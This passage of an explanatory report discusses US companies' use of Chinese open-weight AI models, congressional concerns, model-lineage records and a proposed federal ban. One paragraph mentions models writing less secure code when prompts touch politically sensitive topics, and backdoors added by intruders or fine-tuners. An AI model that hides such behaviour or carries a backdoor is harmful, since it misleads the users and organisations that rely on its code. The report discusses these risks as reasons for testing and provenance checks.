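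Purchase records wouldn't reliably reveal such use either, because nobody has to sign a contract to download open weights. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, yet DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately.

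The chairs compare this with the Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs also worry that Chinese developers answer to Beijing, and that licence terms could tighten or access to newer models could end. These are reasons for a government to want to know a model's origin even if nobody has tampered with it.

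A model's country of origin is poor evidence of tampering, though. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That is a good reason to test the models, but the behaviour could be an unintended side effect of training. A model from a trusted country can also have a backdoor if an intruder or a later fine-tuner added one. Origin also doesn't determine where users' data goes. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, so it doesn't need to send customers' messages to Alibaba.

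The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has since urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

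A US rule on connected cars already provides a precedent for using these records to enforce restrictions on origin. Morgan Lewis describes the rule, in force since March 2025, as restricting certain parts and software linked to China or Russia. Companies must certify that they have investigated their suppliers, and must keep evidence, such as an SBOM, in case the government asks for it.

A ban on Chinese models would make lineage records more valuable to the government but also less reliable. A contractor that could lose its federal business by disclosing a Chinese base model would have a strong reason to leave it out. To enforce the ban, the government would need the right to compare a contractor's weights with those of banned models, and the comparison would probably still miss models distilled from banned ones.
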